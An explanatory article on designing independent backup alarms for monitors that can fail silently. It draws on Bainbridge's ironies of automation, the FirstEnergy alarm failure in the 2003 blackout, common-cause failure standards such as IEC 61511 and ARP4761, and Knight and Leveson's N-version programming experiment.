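# Independent backup alarms for automated monitors that can fail silently

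## What it means for an alarm to fail silently

An alarm fails silently when it loses the ability to warn and gives no sign of the loss. For example, a smoke detector with a dead battery and no low-battery chirp is as quiet as a working one, so the failure becomes apparent only if there is a fire. The automated monitors that watch airliners, chemical plants, power grids and computer networks can fail in the same way, and many more people rely on their silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

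The usual remedy is a *backup alarm*, a second means of warning that still works when the first does not. The *main monitor* is the system that watches for the hazard and should raise the first alarm. Engineers use the term *demand* for an occasion when the hazard is present and the alarm should sound.

### The alarm as a chain

A warning works only if six things happen in order. A sensor detects the hazard. Some logic, which may be a float switch or a large computer program, determines that the reading calls for an alarm. The signal travels to where people are. A horn, lamp or screen presents it. Somebody notices it. That person then responds usefully.

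When a fuel tank is filling from a pipeline, a float rises until a switch closes at a set height. This sends a signal to the control room, where a horn sounds and an operator shuts the valve. If the float sticks, the switch is set wrongly, the cable is cut, the horn is burnt out or the operator is away, the tank overflows.

Alarms can also fail because people silence or misread them. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes a 1987 train accident that killed 16 people, which investigators traced to operators silencing an alert. He also describes the 2010 rupture of an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms reached the control room in Edmonton almost at once, but for over 17 hours the operators took them for signs of a harmless break in the flow. They ran the pumps twice to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out of the hole,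 and over 800,000 gallons escaped. The pipeline's alarms did not fail silently, and a backup that repeated the same ambiguous signal to the same people would probably have changed little.

### Two meanings of silence

Leave the human links aside for a moment and suppose that a monitor either works perfectly or is dead.

| | Monitor working | Monitor dead |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard absent | Silence | Silence |
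| Hazard present | Alarm | Silence |

Three of the four cells are silent. Silence means there is nothing to report in the left-hand column, but it gives no information in the right-hand one. Nobody can tell from silence alone which column they are in.

A monitor's silence is weaker evidence of safety the more likely the monitor is to be dead. Let *h* be the chance that the hazard is present and *d* the chance that the monitor is dead, and assume the two are independent (often they are not, since a fire can burn through the detector's cable). The chance that the hazard is present, given silence, is then *hd* / (*hd* + 1 − *h*). Suppose the hazard is present one time in a thousand. If the monitor is certainly working, silence rules the hazard out. If there is a one in twenty chance that it is dead, silence leaves a risk of about one in 20,000. If it is certainly dead, the risk is one in a thousand,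 the same as with no monitor.

As long as no hazard comes, a working monitor and a failed one give the same output, so a quiet year is no evidence that the monitor still works. If anything, it is less likely to be working than it was a year earlier, because it has had twelve more months in which to break. Yet people tend to trust it more after a quiet year.

Airline maintenance engineers call a function *hidden* if the crew will not notice its loss during normal duties. An engine-fire detector is a good example because it runs on every flight, but its output changes only when there is a fire. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe enough, calls a failure *latent* if nobody detects it and nothing announces it when it occurs. It also defines *exposure time* as the period from when people last know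 that an item works to when they next know that it does. If the item is not tested and does not report its own condition, people find out whether it works only when they next need it, as control-room operators in Ohio did in the blackout of August 2003.

The delay matters because it makes the crew more likely to lose both a device and its backup. Suppose that each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing during a flight. If both work at take-off, both will fail on about one flight in 10,000. If the backup had already failed before take-off, it would still be on board and on the equipment list, but the crew would be left with neither on one flight in 100, which is 100 times as often.

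Some monitors signal their own failure. A monitor that breaks and lights an amber "monitor failed" lamp has stopped guarding, but people know it and can post a lookout, slow down or land. The lamp is a *monitor-failure alert*, a message about the monitor rather than the hazard. A *false alarm* sounds when the hazard is absent. It is hard to overlook, and a single one often does little harm. But Strauch points out that operators who hear repeated false alarms have sometimes acted to silence the source, and a silenced alarm no longer warns them of real hazards.

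Computer scientists use the term "silent failure" differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) calls a failure *signaled* if the system warns that it has lost function and *unsignaled* if it does not. The warning mechanism can itself fail, either by reporting a loss that has not happened or by missing one that has. In this taxonomy, a "silent failure" means that the system delivers nothing at all, and designers may want a system to be "fail-silent". When computers exchange messages constantly, it is easy to notice one that stops, whereas one that keeps sending faulty messages can do real damage. A *heartbeat*, a regular signal whose absence shows that the sender or the path has failed, relies on the same principle. Silence hides a breakdown only if the system is also silent when it is working normally. For an alarm, the silent failure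 to worry about is therefore what the paper calls an unsignaled failure, which includes a status lamp stuck on green, even though the lamp is still lit.

### Bainbridge's question

*Ironies of Automation* is the classic statement of the problem. In it, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the human operator's difficulties instead of removing them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by November 2016.

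Her argument about alarms starts from research on watchkeeping. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces that research to 1943, when Norman Mackworth began a commissioned study of why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He found that people detect fewer targets after the first half hour of a watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the 75 years of work that followed in *The vigilance decrement*. They report that in Mackworth's experiments a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

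Bainbridge went further, writing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour, and that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is therefore "humanly impossible". The laboratory evidence is somewhat weaker, showing that the share of targets people detect falls over time, but not to zero. Psychologists still dispute whether watchers see less well, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or stop looking. The tasks also differ from control room work, since three early curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce come from displays with about 30 targets an hour, whereas a plant operator may wait years for one. That difference probably makes the operator's position worse. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate also describe, between 2% and 36% of trials contained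 a target, and people caught a smaller share of the targets when targets were rarer. The evidence therefore still supports Bainbridge's practical conclusion that monitoring has to be left to an automatic alarm with a sound.

When an alarm monitors automatic equipment, someone still has to notice if the alarm stops working. The operator is unlikely to, because people do not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Managers can require a written log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Where a plant uses a computer because it decides faster, and on more variables, than a person can, nobody can check its decisions in real time. An operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

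Bainbridge gives two very brief answers. She writes that an operator who must notice a rare event quickly needs artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". A later commentary, also called *Ironies of automation* (2020), reads that phrase as the answer to her question about the broken alarm. This seems a fair reading, although she does not develop the idea.

If every alarm needs a backup alarm, the requirement never ends, because the second alarm can fail as silently as the first and so needs a third. Bainbridge raises a similar problem. She considers a screen that shows the operator the correct limits for each stage of a process, then observes that a computer able to generate those limits could also do the monitoring, and asks how the operator is to monitor the computer. More layers also mean more alarm signals, and she warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse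 operators. Strauch gives the example of the Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Several speed and stall alarms went off at once and interfered with the pilots' attempts to work out that ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed.

The regress of alarms watching alarms is less of a problem in practice than in theory. Nobody needs certainty, and each further layer matters only when all the earlier ones have failed, so at some point another layer isn't worth adding. The second alarm can be much simpler than the first, with fewer parts that can break. Two alarms can also check each other. But none of this works if the alarms tend to fail at the same time, and the last alarm in the series has to fail in a way that a person will notice unaided.

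Bainbridge's second answer is that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She was arguing against *graceful degradation*, the ability to get gradually worse instead of stopping, which designers often consider a virtue. She thought it was the wrong aim for a computer that people must supervise, because a controller that compensates for a fault also hides it until the trend is beyond control. The 2020 commentary connects this with what software engineers call gray failure, in which a component is impaired but not plainly down.

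An accident in Strauch's collection closely fits this description. A Boeing 747 bound for San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit. It then sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiraling dive. The pilots recovered and landed the damaged airplane. The alert sounded only after the time when a warning would have been most useful.

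The requirement to "fail obviously" is easier to state than to meet. A broken wire can trip a relay, but nothing comparable happens automatically when a program begins to misjudge its input. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed Bainbridge's problems three decades later and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### Redundancy, independence and diversity

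Bainbridge also cites a suggestion by Jervis and Pope to show the main process information on directly wired displays and use software only for the quantitative detail. Operators can then still see that main information if the computer fails.

*Redundancy* means having more than one way to do the same job, such as two smoke detectors in a hallway. The FAA's stricter definition requires those ways to be independent, but engineers ordinarily use the word for any spare.

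Two devices are *independent* if the failure of one neither causes the other to fail nor makes that more likely, and no single cause can disable both. If the two hallway detectors draw power from the same fuse, they are redundant but not independent. Giving each its own battery removes that shared cause of failure. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

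*Diversity* means building the backup on a different principle, design or data source. Two identical detectors with separate batteries may both miss a slow, smouldering fire, and adding a third of the same model would not help. Diversity protects against shared design weaknesses but not against shared wiring, so a smoke detector and a heat detector on the same fuse are diverse but not independent.

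### Where such alarms are at work

Cockpit alerting systems monitor an aircraft's speed, engines and controls, and warn the pilots with lights, sounds and sometimes a shaking control column. One of the most important warnings is for a stall, the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The FAA applies its system-failure rule to the stall warning, though not to an airplane's natural behavior in a stall.

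In refineries and chemical works, a *safety-instrumented system* consists of sensors, logic and valves or switches that engineers keep separate from normal plant control. When the pressure in a reactor or the level in a tank, for example, reaches a set limit, the system usually acts by itself, for instance by closing a valve, and an alarm informs the operators in the control room. A silent failure therefore removes the automatic action as well as the warning. A well-run plant may go years without reaching the limit, and a seized valve can go unnoticed for all that time.

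A *learned anomaly detector* is a program that learns normal behavior from past data and flags departures from it. It may watch machine vibrations, card payments or network traffic, and it warns an engineer or an analyst. In network security, analysts must investigate each alert individually, and most are false, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. A learned detector can also fail silently even when nothing is broken. If the incoming data *drift*, or move away from the data its developers used to build it, the program may keep running and pass every hardware check while scoring a real hazard as normal.

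## Tracing every way the alarm can go silent

A designer who wants to back up an alarm first needs a list of the ways it can fail. To make one, the designer follows the chain from sensor to response and asks how each link could fail, what the operator would then see, and what would reveal the failure before the alarm is needed. Engineers call this a *failure modes and effects analysis*. With alarms, what the operator would see deserves most of the attention, because if nothing on the screen would change, somebody has to add a check that exposes the failure.

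### Failures at each link

The program that decides when to raise an alarm can crash or hang, and in either case the operator sees no alarms. A crash is easy to detect because the program disappears from the computer's list of running programs. A hung program stays on the list and may still use plenty of processor time, even though it has stopped making progress. Detecting a hang requires checking the program's output, for example by feeding in a made-up event and confirming that an alarm appears on the operator's screen.

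A frozen reading is hard to notice because it looks like a measurement. If the link to the sensor has broken, the screen may keep showing the last value it received, but a rule that flags readings with old time stamps will catch the fault. If the sensor itself has stuck, as the level gauge did on the tank that overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the same wrong number keeps arriving with current time stamps. Detecting that fault requires a second instrument or a rough idea of how the level should be changing.

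The analyst has to find out how the alarm program handles impossible readings. Process plants often send a measurement as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so zero current points to a fault such as a broken wire. If the program discards that reading and skips the comparison with the alarm limit, the broken wire turns off the alarm. A worsening hazard can also turn off the alarm by pushing an instrument past the end of its scale, because the program may discard that reading too.

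A working alarm can also stay silent because it isn't monitoring. For example, someone may have left a fire panel in test mode, or a program may run only when an operator asks for it. People also bypass alarms deliberately, usually to do maintenance or stop a nuisance alarm. Hardware checks don't catch these cases because nothing has broken, so the operator needs a display of the current mode and a list of everything colleagues have disabled.

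Finally, the message may not reach the people who need it. Without a heartbeat signal, nobody at the receiving end will know that the path has failed. Or the alarm may sound in an empty building, or on the phone of someone who doesn't know to pass it on. A wiring diagram doesn't show who will hear the alarm, so the analyst has to set it off and see who responds.

### FirstEnergy's control room, August 14, 2003

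On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, a power failure spread from northern Ohio across eight US states and Ontario and left an estimated 50 million people without electricity. FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio, had lost its alarms almost two hours earlier without knowing it. The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

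FirstEnergy's operators used an energy management system, a group of computers that collected readings from lines and substations, displayed them and raised alarms. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and unchecked readings piled up until they overflowed their allotted memory. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data and passing it to neighboring organizations. The operators could still have found a failed line by searching through many separate displays, but they had no reason to do so.

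At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed, because of the stalled program, a backlog of data for remote terminals, or both. The system then moved everything on that server to a standby, as designed. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the standby failed at 14:54. A standby is a good defense against hardware failure, but here the switchover moved the fault along with the program, so one cause disabled both servers.

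The loss of both servers left visible signs. Screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Strip charts, which draw a reading as a line on moving paper, kept scrolling, but their pens stayed at the last valid measurement and drew straight lines. The task force found no evidence that any operator noticed or reported the charts, although its endnotes mention a recorded conversation at 15:01 about "flatlining". A few charts took their signals directly from instruments and worked all afternoon. Jervis and Pope had suggested directly wired displays like these as a safeguard, but FirstEnergy's showed mainly the grid's frequency, which gave the operators little information about which lines were in service.

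The system also sent monitor-failure alerts to the wrong people. It automatically paged the information technology (IT) staff when substation terminals began going down at about 14:20, and again when the first server and the standby failed. It did not page the operators, and the IT staff did not call them. At 15:08 the staff completed a "warm reboot", a restart of the main server alone. The start-up diagnostics showed the computer and all the expected programs running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the control room whether alarms were arriving.

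By then FirstEnergy had lost its first major line. At 15:05 the 345-kilovolt Harding-Chamberlin line touched an overgrown tree and disconnected while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Two more 345-kilovolt lines disconnected after touching trees, at 15:32 and 15:41, and none of the three losses raised an alarm.

At 15:42 an operator called the IT staff and said, "I think we've got something seriously sick." According to FirstEnergy, this was the first the IT staff had heard of the alarm loss. Another passage in the final report has the IT staff telling the operators, but the recorded call supports the first version. The staff discussed a "cold reboot", a shutdown and restart of the whole system. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the reboot. They did it early the next morning, and the alarms came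 back.

### The calls that operators discounted

The telephone was, in effect, FirstEnergy's unplanned backup alarm. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, called about a shared line that had disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at its end of the line, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP's staff decided to treat their own evidence as a "fluke".

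More calls came from power plants, including the Perry nuclear plant, whose operator reported a spike on the main transformer. At 15:41 a FirstEnergy operator was still suggesting it might be "somebody else's problem". According to the task force, the operators rarely shared such clues with one another. One of them worked across the hall, and each kept a separate handwritten log.

When a caller reports a lost line and no alarm has sounded, either the caller is mistaken or the alarm has failed. The operators considered only the first possibility, so they took the lack of an alarm from a failed monitor as evidence against correct reports. Comparing AEP's report with the actual position of the circuit breakers would have tested both possibilities, but they did this only after the shared line had disconnected for good at 15:41.

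The silence was itself suspicious. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote the industry's reliability rules, noted in its investigation that operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarms, though scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in that time. The failure was silent only because nobody was watching for these to stop. If 40 alarms arrive at random over 90 minutes, the chance of none in a given 15-minute period is about 1 in 800. Real alarms cluster, so quiet periods are more common than that, but a simple timer on the alarm log would probably have led the operators to suspect a fault before the first line failed.

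### The software fault

GE Energy, which supplied the system, took about eight weeks to find the fault. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* describes how GE's engineers worked through roughly a million lines of code and reproduced the failure by adding delays while they fed in alarms. They found a *race condition*, an error that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. Because of a coding mistake, two processes could write to the same block of data at the same time, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

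Corrupted data in a simple list can have this effect. Suppose each entry records where to find the next one, and two processes add entries at the same moment. An entry may end up pointing back to an earlier one, and a program trying to read to the end of the list will then loop forever. Because the program is still busy, a check on whether it is running finds nothing wrong.

This error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and Mike Unum of GE Energy said that the system had run for over three million hours without triggering it. He doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, thought that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build reliable software. It hardly matters for the failure analysis who was right, because an analyst in 2002 who could not have foreseen this race condition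 could still have listed "the alarm program is running but produces no alarms". A check for that would have caught the fault whatever its cause.

FirstEnergy's own experience supported such an entry. Its staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before, though not in this way, and one said that alarm failures were not unusual. So three million hours without one particular error was a poor guide to how often these operators would be without alarms.

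### The table that was missing

The table below shows the analysis FirstEnergy could have done before August 2003. In it, an "ordinary health check" means one like FirstEnergy's, which tested whether a computer or terminal responded and whether the expected programs were running.

| Failure | What the operators see | What would reveal it | Would an ordinary health check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
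| Alarm program hangs | No new alarms; other displays normal | A made-up event that must appear as an alarm on their screen | No, the program is still running |
| Hung program moves to the standby server | No change | The same test after every switchover | No, it finds only the failed server |
| Both servers stop | Slow screens | An automatic page | **Yes** |
| Page goes only to IT staff | Nothing | A trial page, to see who gets it and whom they tell | No |
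| Program is still hung after a restart | Screens recover; still no alarms | A made-up event, and a call to ask whether the alarm arrived | No, the diagnostics pass |
| Strip charts freeze | Straight lines | A flag on any reading that has not updated in a set time | Only indirectly, through the failed servers |
| Substation terminals stop | Nothing in the control room | An automatic page | **Yes** |
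| Overload forecast runs only on request | No warning of an overload | The time of the last run, on permanent display | No, nothing has broken |
| Reading is out of range and the program ignores it | No alarm from that instrument | A monitor-failure alert for invalid readings | No |
| Someone disables an alarm and forgets it | No alarm from that point | A list of disabled alarms, read at each shift change | No |
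| Operators trust a quiet screen over a caller | A quiet screen | A rule to check the breakers and the alarms whenever the two disagree | No |

The out-of-range reading and the forgotten bypass play no part in the task force's account of the alarm failure, but an analyst writing beforehand would have had no reason to leave them out. The overload forecast did matter. FirstEnergy had a program for *contingency analysis*, which calculates whether losing one more line or power plant would overload the rest of the grid. Running it automatically had caused problems since 1995, so staff ran it by hand when they had doubts about the grid. Without alarms, they had no such doubts on August 14 and didn't consult it.

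A table like this looks easier to compile in hindsight than it is. The least obvious entry is the hung program that survives a switchover, which an analyst would have found only by asking exactly what the standby server copies from the main one. Finding the other entries takes no special knowledge of the software.

The ordinary checks fully catch only two of the eleven failures, both of which involve a machine that has stopped. FirstEnergy's checks worked as designed on August 14, but they covered equipment, not the alarm function that the operators had lost. NERC calculated that even if the support staff had told the operators about the server failures and tested everything after the restart, the staff would still not have known that the alarm program had failed for at least 40 minutes, from 14:14 to 14:54. Only a check on the alarm program itself could have revealed the failure during that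 time.

### One cause among several

The task force identified four groups of causes for the blackout, and the alarm failure was part of the second. First, FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how weak the grid around Cleveland and Akron was. Second, FirstEnergy's operators did not recognize that the condition of the company's system was getting worse. Third, the company had let trees grow too close to its lines. Fourth, the organizations that oversaw the regional grid did not provide effective help in real time.

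NERC looked for causes in what people and organizations had decided or neglected, such as running a control room with no way to detect an alarm failure. It did not count the alarm processor's failure itself as a cause. NERC's description is more useful to a designer, because programs will always hang now and then. NERC also judged that each of its causes was necessary for the blackout, but this is hard to establish for the missing alert because it depends on what better-informed operators would have done.

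An alert soon after 14:14 would have given FirstEnergy's operators about 50 minutes before the first major line failed, and over an hour and 50 minutes before the loss of the Sammis-Star line at 16:05 started the uncontrolled spread. The task force's modeling indicated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed would have prevented the blackout. But FirstEnergy had no automatic way to do this, its operators had no simulator training for emergencies, and the control room had no wall map showing which lines were out. The alert would have greatly improved the operators' chances of preventing the blackout, but they might still have acted too late.

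The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was also supposed to keep watch, since it oversaw reliability for 37 control areas, including FirstEnergy's. It was still receiving good data, but its alarms showed only that a breaker had changed position, and its operators had to look up which line that affected. They missed the loss of Harding-Chamberlin and discovered it that evening in the breaker log. NERC found that one of MISO's monitoring tools took its list of out-of-service lines from a shared database that nobody was required to update in real time. MISO's automatic contingency analysis was not working properly either, because it depended on another program that had failed to reach a solution. A failure analysis that covered only the main monitor would miss these faults in the backup.

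### What the recommendations became

The task force pointed out that an alarm system can be set up to signal its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's had no such feature. It recommended annual independent testing and certification of the industry's control systems. It also wanted operators and IT staff trained to recognize abnormal behavior in their automated systems, and it supported a NERC review of the tools that control rooms need, including backups.

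A specific rule on alarm failure took much longer. When NERC petitioned the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve one, it attached the report on the 2003 blackout, a 2008 report on real-time tools and a report on a 2011 outage in the Southwest. FERC issued its order in September 2016, 13 years after the blackout. That November, NERC submitted revised risk ratings for some of the requirements.

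NERC's current *TOP-010-1(i)* requires companies that run transmission lines or balance supply and demand to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies their system operators when the program that produces real-time alarms has failed. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* places the same duty on regional coordinators such as MISO. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* lists no successor to either rule, although it already includes rules dated as far ahead as 2029. In the United States, FERC's *Information Collection Request* still listed TOP-010 among the operating standards in 2025.

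The rule addresses two of the failures at FirstEnergy by requiring that the monitor detect a failed alarm program and that the notice reach the operators. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples. The standard also covers frozen and impossible readings. Companies need criteria for judging the quality of their data, which may include checks for values that are outside a set range or haven't been updated within a set time, and they must show the operators the result.

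An early draft called for an "independent" monitor. The drafters removed the word, for clarity according to NERC, and the monitor may now be a program inside the system it watches, provided that it does not fail when the alarm program does. Even a monitor on the same server could have reported the 14:14 stall well before the server failed at 14:41. Only a monitor running elsewhere could report a fault that stops the whole server at once.

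The rule is weaker on proof of compliance. NERC's wording lets a company offer operator logs or computer printouts as evidence that it has a monitor, but also system specifications, which describe what the equipment should do. The requirement sets no interval for testing the monitor, so a company could show compliance even if its monitor had stopped working months before.

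## Deciding what the backup must not share with the main monitor

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause disables two or more alarms that people had counted as separate. FirstEnergy's standby server failed this way when it took over the stalled alarm program. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

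The same cause can disable both alarms at different times. Suppose salty air corrodes two switches on a coastal tank, and one seizes in March and the other in August. If nobody notices either failure, the tank has no working alarm when it overfills in September. A designer who looks only for sudden events, such as a fire or a lightning strike, will miss slow causes such as corrosion.

### Two candidate backups for one tank

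To look for shared causes of failure, the designer lists everything each alarm needs to work, then traces each item back to see whether both alarms depend on the same thing. For example, two cables may lie in the same trench, where one digger can cut both. The lists should also cover people and paperwork, because one wrong calibration sheet can miscalibrate two instruments that share no wiring.

A large gasoline tank might have a servo gauge as its main monitor. A motor lowers a small weight on a wire to the surface of the liquid, and the length of the wire gives the level. The gauge reports over the site's network to a control computer, which raises an alarm on the operator's screen when the level passes a set limit. The backup could be a second gauge of the same model, connected to the same computer, or a float switch near the top of the tank, with its own cable to a battery-powered horn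 and lamp in the control room. The same technicians would maintain either backup.

| What the main monitor depends on | Would a second identical gauge share it? | Would the float switch share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Separate unit, but the same mechanism and the same ways to stick | No, although a float can also stick |
| Power | Yes | No, it has a battery |
| Network | Yes | No, it has its own cable |
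| Clock | Yes; a stopped clock can make old readings from both gauges look fresh | No, it needs no clock |
| Processor | Yes | No |
| Software | Yes | No |
| Threshold settings | Yes, if both gauges use one stored limit | No; the limit is the height of the switch, which an installer can still get wrong |
| Display | Yes | Separate horn and lamp, but the same room and the same operator |
| Maintenance crew | Yes | Yes |
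| Design assumptions | Yes | Some, such as the density of the liquid and the time an operator needs to respond |

The second gauge protects against a fault in one instrument and very little else. The float switch avoids most of the items on the list, mainly because it has so few parts. Running one cable straight from the switch to the horn removes the need for a network, clock, processor or software.

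But the float switch has its own weaknesses. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007), written after the 2005 explosion at an English fuel depot, warns that technicians cannot fully test such a switch in place without raising the liquid to the alarm level. This risks an overflow, and sites are often reluctant to do it. A simple switch also cannot report its own faults, so a failed one can go unnoticed on the tank roof for years.

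The second gauge has the advantage of reading continuously, so the computer can compare the two gauges and flag any difference long before the tank is full. A float switch gives the computer nothing to compare until the liquid reaches it. A site that can afford both should probably use the float switch as the backup alarm and the second gauge to check the first. If it can afford only one, it should buy the switch and test it diligently.

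### What the standards ask for

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety-instrumented systems in the process industries, requires designers to assess whether common causes could defeat several layers of protection together, or a layer of protection and the normal control system. They must consider independence, diversity and physical distance. The standard does not require total separation, but if a company has not built its control system to the standard, it must keep that system separate enough that a control fault cannot undermine the protection.

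IEC 61511 is strictest about sharing a device whose failure could both create the need for the alarm and silence it. Designers may not share such a device unless they have analyzed the arrangement and shown that the overall risk is acceptable. For example, suppose the gauge that controls the filling of a tank also feeds the overfill alarm. If the gauge reads low, the control system keeps pumping and the alarm stays silent. Sharing a gauge that plays no part in control is less dangerous because its failure does not cause an overflow.

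For British fuel depots, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board went further and recommended that every site storing large amounts of gasoline have overfill protection that was physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. This protection covered the whole chain, including the level sensor, the logic and an independent means of stopping the flow. The board also wanted the receiving site to be able to stop a delivery without relying on a distant pipeline operator or a communications link.

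The board also recommended that the protection be automatic. Existing standards recognized the value of a separate high-level sensor, but they generally let it sound an alarm and leave the rest to the operator. In the board's view, this left the operator as a common cause of failure. An emergency elsewhere on the site might distract the person watching the gauge, who would then also fail to respond to the backup alarm. A valve that closes by itself does not need that person's attention. By this reasoning, the float switch and horn in the table would be an inadequate backup for a large gasoline tank, even with well-separated wiring.

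An industry task group had stopped short of recommending automatic protection, but its successor accepted the idea. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, made fully automatic overfill protection the benchmark for gasoline tanks with walls over 5 meters high that fill at more than 100 cubic meters an hour. The protection had to reach safety integrity level 1, the least demanding of the four grades of reliability in IEC 61511. The document is guidance, not law. Where an existing site could not reasonably meet the benchmark in full, the company and the regulators had to settle how far the site should comply.

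Aircraft manufacturers search for shared causes more systematically, using a method called *common mode analysis*. SAE International, an engineering society, set it out in ARP4761 in 1996 and revised the document as ARP4761A in 2023. The analysis starts from a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. Wherever the tree requires two failures together, such as "main alarm fails and backup alarm fails", the engineers have usually multiplied the two probabilities. That is valid only if the failures are independent, so somebody has to check their independence at each of these points.

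The analyst checks each claim against a list of possible shared sources of failure, including errors in the requirements, common software or components, a bad manufacturing batch, installation, maintenance, calibration and the surrounding environment. For each source, the analyst either shows that it cannot defeat both items or sends the design back for a change. Two companion studies cover causes that a wiring diagram would not show. In a *zonal safety analysis*, engineers examine each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbors. In a *particular risks analysis*, they consider events such as a burst tire, a bird strike or a disintegrating engine. The 2023 revision keeps all three analyses and adds a method for tracing how one failure sets off others.

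A plant engineer can adopt the most useful part of this without the rest of the paperwork. If a safety calculation multiplies two failure probabilities, the engineer should be able to say who checked that the failures were independent and what list they checked against.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

It is harder to give the backup separate design assumptions from the main monitor than to give it separate cables. One possible remedy is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Many engineers had assumed that the versions would fail independently, in which case two of them would hardly ever fail on the same input.

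Knight and Leveson tested the assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult textbooks but could not discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, so that the entrance test would not filter out faults the programs had in common.

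The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. Each case produced 241 results, and a program failed if any of them was wrong. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on about 126 cases, a tenth as many. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed together. The students' distance from one another made little difference, since every shared fault the researchers analyzed involved programs from both universities.

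The overlap was also very uneven. Suppose an engineer had chosen version 8, a Virginia program that failed 323 times, as the main monitor. The table uses Knight and Leveson's published counts to show how four of the Irvine programs would have performed as its backup.

| Backup program | Its own failures | Failures shared with version 8 | Shared failures expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
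| Version 20 | 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| Version 26 | 883 | 110 | 0.3 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 3.1 |
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 | 0.1 |

As a backup to version 8, version 20 would have added nothing, because it failed on every case that version 8 failed on. Version 22 was the worst program in the experiment, yet it would have covered all but 36 of version 8's failures. A backup's overall failure rate is therefore a poor guide to its value. The designer needs to know how often the backup works when the main monitor has failed, and in this experiment nobody could have known that before running the tests.

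About half of the 45 faults in the experiment involved two or more programs. These shared faults came mostly from parts of the problem that were hard for everybody. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of those values. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

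### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, whose taxonomy distinguishes signaled from unsignaled failures, and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They had promoted N-version programming, and they argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom version of it. In their view, the specification was too short to allow much diversity, and the student programmers had tested their programs too little. A later UCLA experiment produced six programs under a stricter process, and its researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

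Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on average seven times in 10,000 cases, which was better than any rate the UCLA group had published. They argued that a short specification leaves more room for diversity because it does not tell programmers how to do the job. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and laid down the algorithms in detail. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, but a backup fails whenever both programs go wrong on the same input, even if the faults look different.

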